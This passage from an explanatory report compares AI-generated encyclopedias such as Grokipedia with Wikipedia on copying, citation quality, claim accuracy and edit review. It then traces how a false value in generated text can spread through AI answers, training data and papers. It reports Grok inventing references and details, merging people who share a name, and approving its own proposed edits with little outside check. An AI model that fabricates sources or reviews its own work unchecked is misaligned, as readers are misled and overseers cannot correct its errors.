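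So political instructions seem to have little effect on how these models write about quantum physics. But the paper gives no accuracy figures for these articles. An article that wrongly described tunnelling as a particle climbing quickly over an energy barrier could have the same word counts as a correct one.

The main collection is also a poor test of scientific knowledge, because its instructions tell the model to link to people, places, organisations, events and works, and forbid links to general concepts and disciplines. An article about quantum physics would therefore be more likely to link to Niels Bohr than to tunnelling. LLMpedia's article *Science* is mostly names, from Aristotle to the Wellcome Trust, and explains hardly any science. Seven of its 95 links led to new articles.

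GPTKB v1.5 at least has accuracy figures for science. In the check by Ghosh and colleagues, a model rated 70.6% of the scientific claims true and 23.8% false, somewhat worse than for claims about places (75.7% and 17.5%). But science accounted for only 0.2% of a sample of 1,000 subjects. The claims are also isolated, such as who first described a species, so the figures don't measure how well a model can explain a mechanism or derive a result from memory.

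## Grokipedia, a generated encyclopedia in public use

Grokipedia is a generated encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI wants people to use instead of Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles, adds the citations and decides which changes to make. LLMpedia, by contrast, was built to study the knowledge in language models.

xAI launched the site on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. By August 2026 it had more than 6 million, as DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. They cite an outside estimate of 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Grokipedia's own counter shows over 83 million views since launch for the article on Barack Obama alone. At the June rate the whole site would have had only about 60 million visits by then, so the counter probably includes a lot of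 automated traffic.

xAI has said little about how it makes the articles. The journalist Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes Musk in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026). According to Musk, programmers told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify, and delete." PolitiFact quotes a podcast on which Musk said this meant researching the rest of the internet, fixing Wikipedia's mistakes and adding context. Many articles carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok".

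On launch day Musk also called Grokipedia "fully open source". Two days later, xAI still hadn't released the site's code, according to Wikipedia's article on Grokipedia. Saeed and Razniewski write that the company discloses no methodology. Outsiders therefore have to guess how Grok chooses its sources and checks facts.

### How much comes from Wikipedia

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares nearly every Grokipedia article, downloaded within three days of the site's launch, with the Wikipedia article of the same title. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise but did this study independently.) Grokipedia had only about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects received roughly 69% of English Wikipedia's page views that month.

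Of the articles, 56% had a notice that the content came from Wikipedia. Some of the others also contained text copied from Wikipedia. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no notice, but it shared whole sentences with Wikipedia's article, including the error "Commissioned on 1996".

To measure similarity, Triedman and Mantzarlis had a small model turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computed how closely the lists matched. A score of 1 means a perfect match. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 and the rest 0.77. A score of 0.77 isn't proof of copying, because any two texts on the same subject will have similar meanings. When Saeed and Razniewski made a comparable measurement on 1,000 heavily edited subjects, LLMpedia scored 0.77 even though its model couldn't look at Wikipedia while writing, and Grokipedia scored 0.81. The two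 studies used different models to produce the numbers, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

Wording is a better clue to whether Grok worked from Wikipedia's text. Taha Yasseri and Saeedeh Mohammadi, in *How similar are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025), used TF-IDF similarity, which compares the mix of words in two texts and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Texts with the same mix score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Saeed and Razniewski report that Grokipedia scored 0.46 to 0.49 against Wikipedia in that study. In their own test, Grokipedia scored 0.49 and LLMpedia 0.26. Grokipedia also shared about three times as many three-word sequences with Wikipedia as LLMpedia did (7.9% against 2.6%). These results suggest that Grok did work from Wikipedia's text, even for articles it rewrote heavily.

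### Where the citations lead

Wikipedia's volunteers keep a list of about 880 websites whose reliability they have often discussed. Triedman and Mantzarlis used it to compare the citations in the two encyclopedias:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sites | 0.04% | 0.1% |
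| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |

This test favours Wikipedia, whose editors wrote the list and try to follow it. But Wikipedia also did better on a set of outside ratings, with 27.4% of its citations going to sites in the upper part of the scale, against 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's figure in the last row is higher partly because it cited twice as many sources, which gives each article more chances to include a bad one. Doubling the sources would raise the share from 0.6% to only about 1.2%, though, and Grokipedia's was 5.5%. Among the articles without a Wikipedia notice, it was 11.7%, against 0.9% for Wikipedia's versions.

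Grokipedia rarely cited the most notorious sites. Of its roughly 40 million citations, 42 were to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and 34 were to the conspiracy site InfoWars.

*Epistemic Substitution*, by Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), covers a more recent version of Grokipedia. In September 2026 they collected 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-revised articles and their Grokipedia counterparts, containing nearly 600,000 citations in total. A model sorted every citation into one of eight types, such as academic work, journalism or user-generated content. Academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's, while journalism made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to user-generated content was 4.9 times as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, and the share to material from think tanks and campaign groups was 2.7 times as large.

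The sorting was less reliable for borderline cases. A second model agreed with the first on 82% of a test sample, and human coders also disagreed with each other on most of the items where the models differed. Such mistakes would blur the line between news and opinion, for example, but are unlikely to produce a gap as large as the one in academic sources.

Triedman and Mantzarlis seem to contradict this. They found that Grokipedia relied more on academic sources than Wikipedia did, but they counted websites. Among the 100 sites that each encyclopedia cited most, 19 of Grokipedia's were academic and only 2 of Wikipedia's. Mehdizadeh and colleagues counted individual citations and classified each by the work it cites, not by the website that hosts it. Suppose a Wikipedia article cites four scholarly books through Google Books, and its Grokipedia counterpart cites one paper on a journal's website.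 Counting websites gives Grokipedia one academic source and Wikipedia none, while counting works gives Wikipedia four and Grokipedia one. About 10% of the Wikipedia citations in the newer study linked to Google Books or the Internet Archive, and many others were to books with no link at all. The website count also covers only the top 100 sites, which account for just 25% to 30% of all citations.

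The two studies also differ on which encyclopedia cites more sources. At launch, Grokipedia's articles cited about twice as many as Wikipedia's. In the newer study, Grokipedia's articles cited fewer, an average of 258 against Wikipedia's 337, although they were somewhat longer. The studies probably differ because of the articles chosen. Grok can easily double the sources of a short, neglected article, but people have spent years adding references to Wikipedia's most-revised articles.

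Neither study checked whether the sources support the claims. Whether a source is a news report or a journal article doesn't establish that it is right, and an article about Stormfront could reasonably cite Stormfront. PolitiFact did read articles to check this and found that where Grokipedia departed from Wikipedia's text, the new material lacked references, had citations that didn't support it, or was misleading or opinionated.

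### Checking the claims

Saeed and Razniewski also ran their claim check on LLMpedia's and Grokipedia's articles about the same 1,000 subjects:

| | Grokipedia | LLMpedia |
|---|---|---|
| **Checked against Wikipedia** | | |
| Supported | 79.1% | 86.0% |
| Refuted | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Unverifiable | 19.1% | 13.3% |
| **Checked against approved websites** | | |
| Supported | 73.4% | 76.3% |
| Refuted | 1.7% | 0.7% |
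| Unverifiable | 24.9% | 23.0% |

This is surprising, because an encyclopedia that starts from Wikipedia should agree with it more often than one written from memory.

Successful corrections of Wikipedia can't explain much of the gap in refuted claims. Correcting Wikipedia is Grokipedia's purpose, and a successful correction would count as a refuted claim, but Grokipedia's claims were refuted just as often on the websites, which exclude Wikipedia and its copies. The difference in supported claims is harder to interpret. Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,376 words and LLMpedia's 2,016, and a longer article has more room for details that are true but too minor to appear in Wikipedia. On the websites, the gap in supported claims shrinks to less than 3 points.

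The method may make Grokipedia look better than it is. As with LLMpedia, the checked claims may come mostly from the beginning of each article. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's articles are most similar to Wikipedia's at the beginning and become steadily less similar after that.

An article's length also affects how many errors a reader will meet. At the density of claims assumed earlier for LLMpedia, a Grokipedia article of average length would contain about 1,700 claims, and about 30 of them would be refuted at a rate of 1.8%. The same calculation gives about 4 refuted claims for an LLMpedia article. These estimates are crude, partly because long articles repeat claims, but the gap per article is much wider than the gap in the table.

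Adair's experience fits this estimate. He read Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about himself and found 32 errors. Few people could check it better, though it is only one article and he has a personal interest in it. Wikipedia's article about him has 700 words and, he says, no errors. The Grokipedia article explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times and gives his academic title four times. Adair, who teaches journalism at Duke University, would give its writing a D.

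Only seven of the 32 errors were details that Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College. Invented facts need a different fix from misread or mixed-up sources. A second Grokipedia article had merged Adair with a baseball player of the same name, so the journalist appeared to have spent 19 years in the minor leagues and managed the Chicago White Sox before winning a Pulitzer Prize. Saeed and Razniewski suspect that Grokipedia's confusion of people and things with similar names partly explains their result. In *Grokipedia: a first look*, Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, traced several inaccuracies in the first version to bad sources, which Grok had relied on even when other sources disagreed.

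Adair also found strengths. Grok is good at finding obscure details online, and it adds context that Wikipedia often lacks. Wikipedia's article about him is accurate but dwells on minor events, underplays larger ones and includes no criticism of his work. He thinks Wikipedia's overworked editors could use AI for this kind of research. Triedman and Mantzarlis give a similar example. Wikipedia's section on the career of the Canadian actress Ellen David was one long sentence listing her films, which Grokipedia turned into a readable summary with a table of roles.

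### Science and medicine

Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared the sources cited in Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles, including 73 pairs on science, technology and medicine. In these pairs, academic work made up 25% of the citations in the average Grokipedia article and 35% in Wikipedia's, a smaller gap than in other fields. Companies' own publications made up 19% in Grokipedia and 11% in Wikipedia. A company is a reasonable source for the technical specifications of its phone but a poor one for the benefits of its drug, and the figures don't separate the two. Some pairs hardly differed. For example, the two articles on tropical cyclones had almost the same mix of sources.

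Science articles may also have changed less than those on other subjects at first. In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grok's rewriting was concentrated in biographies and articles on politics, society and history. A physics article copied from Wikipedia would have been about as accurate as the original.

In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, writes that Grokipedia's vaccine coverage left readers unsure whether vaccines cause autism (they don't) and gave prominent space to discredited figures with retracted papers. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 180 Grokipedia citations to Stormfront, InfoWars and the anti-vaccine site Natural News, including 104 to Natural News. Wikipedia cited none of the three.

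A better test of medical articles would compare them with a standard textbook. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014) did this for 100 drugs in the German Wikipedia and found the information 99.7% accurate but only 83.8% complete, with similar results in English. Information on how the body absorbs and removes a drug was the least complete, at 68%. Anyone with a pharmacology textbook could repeat this for Grokipedia, and measuring completeness would show whether its much longer articles contain more of what a student needs.

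### How a correction gets in

Readers couldn't change anything in Grokipedia at launch, but a few weeks later xAI let them suggest edits. According to *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, a reader highlights a passage, clicks a button and fills in a form with a summary of the change and, optionally, new text and sources. Grok then approves or rejects the suggestion. A public log on each article lists the suggestions as "in review", "approved", "rejected" or "implemented".

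In the first months, half of all suggested edits got a decision within about three minutes, according to figures from Columbia University's Tow Center that DiResta and Robertson cite. The Columbia Journalism Review published the centre's analysis as *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). By then, Grok was proposing more than three quarters of the edits as well as judging them. It accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

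Grok rejects a fair number of its own proposals. It once proposed adding to a politician's article that she had refused a television interview, then rejected the edit as a distraction from more notable events. But a model that reviews its own proposals is a weak check on facts because it can repeat its errors in the review, just as two models with shared errors can miss each other's mistakes. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although the batch released the day before had mentioned him several times. It is also unclear how much Musk can influence Grok's decisions.

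### Five months without corrections

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed suggestions that had gone unanswered for more than six weeks. They first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted a simple, well-documented update saying that SpaceX had first sold shares to the public on 12 June. That suggestion also went unanswered, as did the same one from other readers.

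They then collected 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found practically no decisions after 24 April. On the ChatGPT article, for example, Grok approved 12 edits submitted on 24 April, but every later one was still "in review" in August. Reviews had stalled on both popular and obscure articles, so a problem with particular topics is unlikely.

The halt affected the text as well as the queue. DiResta and Robertson compared an internet archive's copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April, and found no changes to the body text. If those pages were a random sample, this would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of pages had changed. Archives favour popular pages, but a working encyclopedia would update those most.

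In total, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People were submitting about 216 a week after April, so only about 3,000 of these could have arrived during the halt. Many of the others had apparently gone unanswered while the system was still running.

The log is unreliable. A mass rewrite on 14 March seems to have removed many of the passages that readers had highlighted, and the software then relabelled old approvals as rejections because it couldn't find the passages. An early copy of the log lists ten edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales as approved by Grok. Nine of them now appear as rejected, although the article seems to contain the changes. An approval rate calculated from the current log will therefore be too low. A live feed of all edits, which the Tow Center had used for its data, had also disappeared by early March.

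xAI announced none of this. Thirteen volunteers had submitted about 43% of all human suggestions, and one of them had made more than 8,000. A frequent contributor wrote that somebody from xAI had acknowledged the problem but couldn't give a status update.

Adair reports that Grok resumed work in late September. On 30 September, the Russian business site rb.ru reported in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* ("Grok has started checking articles in Elon Musk's AI encyclopedia again"; Монахова, 2026) that Grok had already checked the pages on Obama and Musk.

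### Accuracy and correction

An audit of claims measures only how accurate an encyclopedia is on one day. Its later accuracy also depends on how quickly it corrects mistakes. In an invented example, encyclopedia A starts with 1% of its claims false and corrects nothing, while events make another 0.2% outdated every month. After a year, 3.4% are false. Encyclopedia B starts with 3% false, and its claims become outdated at the same rate, but it corrects a fifth of its false claims each month. It becomes more accurate than A after four months and ends the year with about 1% false. A claim check from early 2026 is therefore a poor guide to an encyclopedia that then went unchanged for five months.

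Wikipedia has a much stronger system for correction. Almost a million people edit it each year, and anyone can see every change, who made it and what other editors objected to. *Adding evidence of the effects of treatments into relevant Wikipedia pages* (2020) describes further safeguards. Editors get alerts when a page they follow changes, software filters some edits, and administrators can lock disputed pages or block vandals. An older comparison suggests that openness helps. *Social Media* (2014), a review of medical uses of such sites, describes a study in which drug information improved over 90 days on Wikipedia but not on Medpedia, a medical wiki with a more restrictive editing process.

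Wikipedia's openness also causes problems. Most people can put a false statement into most articles, and on a page that nobody follows it may stay there for a long time. The complete history records who wrote a sentence and when, but not whether it is true, and Semnani and colleagues' estimate of contradictions shows that many errors survive. The rules on sources are also loose in practice, since 22% of the Wikipedia articles in Triedman and Mantzarlis's comparison cited at least one site that Wikipedia's own editors consider generally unreliable. Volunteers write about what interests them, which leaves women and poorer countries underrepresented. The conflict-of-interest policy also bars Adair from editing the article about him, even though he knows exactly what is wrong with it. Grokipedia would have let him suggest a change and, before April, would probably have responded within minutes.

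Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its text and continue the work if its owner loses interest, and xAI has already copied hundreds of thousands of its articles. Grokipedia's contributors, by contrast, could only wait when xAI stopped reviewing edits.

An auditor can test how well an encyclopedia corrects errors about as directly as how accurate it is. DiResta and Robertson's SpaceX update was a single-case test of this kind. An auditor could report a few hundred documented errors from different subjects and record how many the encyclopedia fixes, how long the fixes take, and whether the log still shows each decision six months later.

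## When generated text becomes a source

Even if an encyclopedia corrects an error quickly, other texts may already have repeated it. An AI assistant can retrieve and cite an article, a company can train a new model on it, or a person can copy from it into a paper or another encyclopedia.

Suppose the drug from the section on mathematical proofs has a true rate constant of 0.2 per hour, but a generated encyclopedia gives 0.1, and therefore a half-life of 7 hours instead of 3.5.

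### Retrieval: an assistant cites the article

When somebody asks an AI assistant how long the drug lasts, the assistant searches the web, picks a few pages and writes an answer from them. If it picks the encyclopedia's article, the answer may be "7 hours", with a link. Checking whether the linked page supports the claim won't reveal the error, because the article does contain the false constant. To catch it, the assistant or its user has to look for the measurement behind the number.

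AI assistants have cited generated encyclopedias. In January 2026, the Guardian tested ChatGPT with GPT-5.2. According to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*, ChatGPT used Grokipedia for claims about the Iranian government's ties to a telephone company and about Richard Evans, a historian who was an expert witness in a libel trial involving a Holocaust denier. It didn't use Grokipedia for a question about media bias against Donald Trump. In *Is Wikipedia's End Near?*, Rahul M (2026) reports nine Grokipedia citations across more than a dozen questions. The test was too small to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

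Marketing companies have larger counts because they track millions of prompts. Hart (2026), in *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, an article for The Verge, reports these figures from the company Ahrefs (the rates are calculated from its counts):

| Assistant | Prompts | Answers citing Grokipedia | Per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.6 million | 263,000 | 19,000 |
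| Gemini | 9.5 million | 8,600 | 900 |
| Copilot | 14 million | 7,700 | 550 |
| Google's AI Overviews | 120 million | 567 | 5 |
| Perplexity | 14 million | 2 | 0.1 |

English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million of the ChatGPT answers, about 11 times as many as Grokipedia. Another company, Profound, estimated that Grokipedia received only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations. Profound's figure is lower than Ahrefs' partly because one answer can contain many citations. But even with 15 citations per answer, Ahrefs' figure would be about 0.13% of citations, so the two companies probably track quite different questions. The true rate for ordinary users could be well below the one in the table.

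In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, an Ahrefs analysis, Law (2026) counted 24.9 million citations of Wikipedia and 356,200 of Grokipedia across AI systems in March 2026. Wikipedia had 70 times as many citations but an estimated 1,615 times as many page views from search engines. Relative to visits to its own pages, Grokipedia therefore reaches people through AI answers much more than Wikipedia does.

OpenAI told The Verge that ChatGPT aims to draw on a broad range of sources and shows them so that users can judge their reliability. It also filters out links associated with severe harms, but a wrong rate constant is unlikely to trigger that filter. Perplexity stressed its focus on accuracy and wouldn't comment on the risks of citing AI-generated material. Google declined to comment, Anthropic declined to answer on the record, and xAI didn't reply. OpenAI's answer leaves the checking to users, which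 is reasonable when they can assess the source, but somebody who opens the link to learn about the drug will find the same 0.1 again.

These counts don't measure how many of the answers repeated an error. They also cover only one site, which an assistant could easily recognise by its address, while most generated pages are harder to recognise.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, looked for AI-generated pages among the sources that chatbots cite. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, taken from people's real queries. They ran an AI-text detector on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract. The detector marked 16% as AI-generated. The share was highest for Copilot (28%) and lowest for ChatGPT (7%).

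The detector made no mistakes on 200 texts that people had written before 2022, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. If it missed the same proportion everywhere, the true share would be about 23%. But it may also have flagged some pages that people wrote and only polished with AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the pages were accurate, so the 16% isn't an error rate.

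In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested how answers change as generated pages become more common. They collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then added to each set as many as 20 pages that a small model had written by combining the originals. Once the generated pages made up 67% of the collection, they filled about 80% of the top ten search results. The accuracy of the answers stayed between 68% and 71%.

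This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the answers barely improved even though they drew on better pages. A model judge rated 67% of the generated pages correct, compared with 52% of the originals. The generated pages also all came from the same originals, so if one of those had contained the false constant, several rewrites of it could have filled the results.

The team also tested pages in which a model had deliberately replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. When these pages made up 67% of the collection, they took 19% of the top ten places under BM25, a standard method that ranks pages by matching words, and almost none under a ranking model. The model that wrote the answers rarely cited them with either method, and accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68% to 66%. But the model wrote these pages without using the originals, so they differed from the other generated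 pages in more than their errors. A single wrong number in an otherwise good article would probably be harder to filter out.

### Training: a new model learns the constant

A company that trains a model on web pages may collect the encyclopedia's article along with everything copied from it. The finished model may then give the constant as 0.1 from memory, without linking to a source. The company could catch the error when it selects the training text, or when it tests the model on drug data before release. After release, correcting the encyclopedia won't change what the model has already learned.

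Research on training with generated text has mostly dealt with a different problem, model collapse, in which models get worse as each is trained on the output of earlier ones. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in Nature in 2024. According to *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025), rare material disappears first, and eventually the output hardly varies.

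Rare topics can disappear from generated text partly because of sampling. If one text in 1,000 mentions a rare enzyme, a sample of 1,000 generated texts has a 37% chance of not mentioning it. A model trained only on that sample cannot learn about the enzyme, and neither can its successors unless somebody adds text from elsewhere.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text on the web doesn't usually replace the old text. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the next model's error on unseen text rose with every round. When the team added them to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this experiment shows the value of keeping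 the starting data, not of human writing in particular.)

The team also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so 100 rounds add 100 times as much as one. With accumulation, the error added in round i shrinks like 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many rounds there are. If each round generates more data but the original isn't kept, the added error shrinks only like 1/i, and the total grows slowly without limit.

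Even with accumulation, the error rose slowly in an experiment with pictures of faces, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the growing mixture can end up worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persisted even when real and generated data were mixed, and suggests that models may need fresh real data in every round. Some of this disagreement is about definitions, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays below some limit, even if that limit is higher than the starting error.

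### Filtering the training text

Companies usually filter generated text before training on it, often with another model. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering prevents collapse. They trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, had it generate more, kept only those a checker accepted, and retrained it on them. After 40 rounds, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the checker, the digits became much worse.

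Filtering can work very well for a while. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which filtered generated data was better for training than unfiltered data, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written data.

In the long run, though, Yi and colleagues prove for a linear model that repeated retraining leads to whatever the checker believes. Suppose a model has correctly learned that the drug's constant is 0.2 and generates values scattered around it, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The checker believes the constant is about 0.12 and accepts anything within 0.1 of that, from 0.02 to 0.22. It accepts the true value but rejects the roughly one-third of generated values above 0.22, and almost none at the low end. The accepted values average about 0.17, so the next model learns that instead. The same thing happens in later rounds until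 the models reach 0.12. With a stricter checker, they still reach 0.12, but at a different speed.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes this as moving collapse rather than eliminating it, because the model drifts towards the checker's errors. The paper counts this as an advantage because people can measure those errors on a separate set of difficult cases. That is a fair point, but somebody has to know the right answers to those cases. If the checker learned the incorrect value 0.1 from the same encyclopedia as the model, their answers will match and the filter will let the error through. A strict filter may even reject the correct value.

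### Losing variety and keeping a falsehood

A false constant can persist in a model that shows no sign of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured how well their models predicted unseen text, and one wrong number among millions of sentences would hardly affect that. Their remedy of keeping all the old text doesn't help either, because a company that did so would also keep the false article.

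Model collapse might even preserve an error and lose the true value. If one paper reports the measured value of 0.2 and 50 generated pages repeat 0.1, the true value is rarer and so more likely to disappear.

Retraining can also create new falsehoods. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that language models trained on generated text can remain fluent while becoming less accurate. In an example from *ForTIFAI* (2025), a passage about the basketball player Michael Jordan's gambling losses stayed coherent but became factually wrong over six stages of retraining. This single passage illustrates how errors arise, but it doesn't measure how often they do or show how long they last. A better test would be to plant a known false claim in the training text and count how often later models repeat it. Neither Gerstgrasser and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues did this.

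### Copying: people put the constant into papers

A researcher in a hurry might take the constant from the encyclopedia, or from an assistant that cites it, and use it in a paper. The researcher could catch the error by looking for the original measurement, and a reviewer could catch it by asking for it. If neither does, the paper becomes a respectable source for the false constant.

An AI writing assistant may also invent a reference to support a claim. Rasheed and colleagues write that such references have appeared in papers at leading venues and that fabricated papers have reached Google Scholar. They give no counts, so their account is evidence that the problem exists but doesn't show how common it is. Baethge and Jergas found that misquotation of real sources was already common in medicine without AI.

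Generated encyclopedias can contain invented references too. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), the journalist Charlie Savage writes that Grokipedia's article about him got his biography right, but its criticism of him relied on articles that don't exist and episodes that never happened. He could recognise this immediately because it was about his own work, but other readers would have had to search for the articles. An invented reference is easier to catch than a false constant that cites a real source, because a program can check whether the cited work exists.

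Wikipedia has tightened its rules to keep such text out. A November 2025 guideline, quoted in Willison (2025), said only that editors shouldn't use language models to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a broader rule against using them to generate or rewrite article content. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reports about AI text had been overwhelming editors. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2.

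Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that editors may also use models for translation. The German Wikipedia had already adopted a more comprehensive ban, with the support of almost two thirds of participants.

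These reports describe the vote on the English rule and its wording, but not whether the rule has reduced AI text or errors. Enforcement will be difficult if detectors miss as much as the one in Allaham and Diakopoulos's study. People can also check the references directly. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, staff at Wiki Education, which runs programs for new editors, describe spot-checking those editors' work, mainly to make sure the cited sources were real.

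The false constant could get past both the rule and that check. The rule covers only how editors write their text, so an editor could write the sentence without AI and cite a real paper whose author took the number from a generated encyclopedia.

### When a copy looks like confirmation

Suppose the encyclopedia later updates its article on the drug. Its software looks for a source for the constant, finds the paper that copied it, and cites that paper. The article now has a real reference that supports its claim, so it would pass the kind of grading the experts gave WikiCrow. An assistant that finds both the article and the paper may report that two sources agree, although no one ever measured a value of 0.1.

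Agreement is much weaker evidence when one source has copied the other. Suppose two sources are each right 90% of the time, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong value one time in ten. If they are independent and agree, the chance that they are both wrong is about 1 in 800. If the second copied the first, the chance is still 1 in 10, and adding 20 more copies doesn't lower it.

Reference lists often don't reveal the copying. At launch, more than half of Grokipedia's articles had a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, but Triedman and Mantzarlis found only 445 citations of Wikipedia and its sister sites in the whole encyclopedia, about 1 in 100,000. Judged by citations alone, the two encyclopedias would look almost independent. Copies of a single article can also look like separate sources. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad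 at Citing News* reports that AI search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of news articles.

To confirm the constant, a checker has to count independent measurements, not pages that repeat it. Two laboratories that each measured the drug in their own patients can confirm each other's results. Publication dates also help. If the article contained the number before the paper was published, the paper can't be the article's original source.

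### What might stop the spread

**Labels of origin** would help only if publishers used them and search software or readers acted on them. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the pages flagged by their detector and found no disclosure of AI use on any of them. Grokipedia is openly AI-written, and assistants cite it anyway. A label would also be lost when a person copied the constant into their own paper. Labels seem more useful against model collapse, where the origin of the text matters more than the truth of any one claim.

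**Records of what each claim depends on** address the problem more directly. If the paper's author had recorded that 0.1 came from an encyclopedia article with no measurement behind it, a program could have prevented the article from citing the paper as confirmation. According to Rasheed and colleagues, the existing W3C standard, PROV, records how a system produced an output but not which evidence supports which claim. Their own proposal would record that, but they haven't shown that it stops errors from spreading. In a small practical example, OpenAI withdrew a paper with a sign error and two others that the error had undermined. OpenAI had published all three the day before, and tracing a constant through thousands of websites would be far harder.

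**Recall** means correcting or withdrawing everything that relied on the error, starting with the original article. Even this first step can fail, as it did when edits to Grokipedia stalled. Most of the waiting suggestions were probably not spam, since DiResta and Robertson report that 97% of all submissions were labelled as factual updates and that Grokipedia had accepted 76.5% of these before the halt.

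After someone corrects the article, an assistant that retrieves the new version can give the right constant. A model that learned the old value may keep giving it until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Journals can already retract papers, even on a large scale. Rasheed and colleagues report that investigations of fraudulent papers at Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley, led to more than 11,300 retractions by 2024. That figure doesn't include corrections to the papers and encyclopedia articles that had cited the retracted work.
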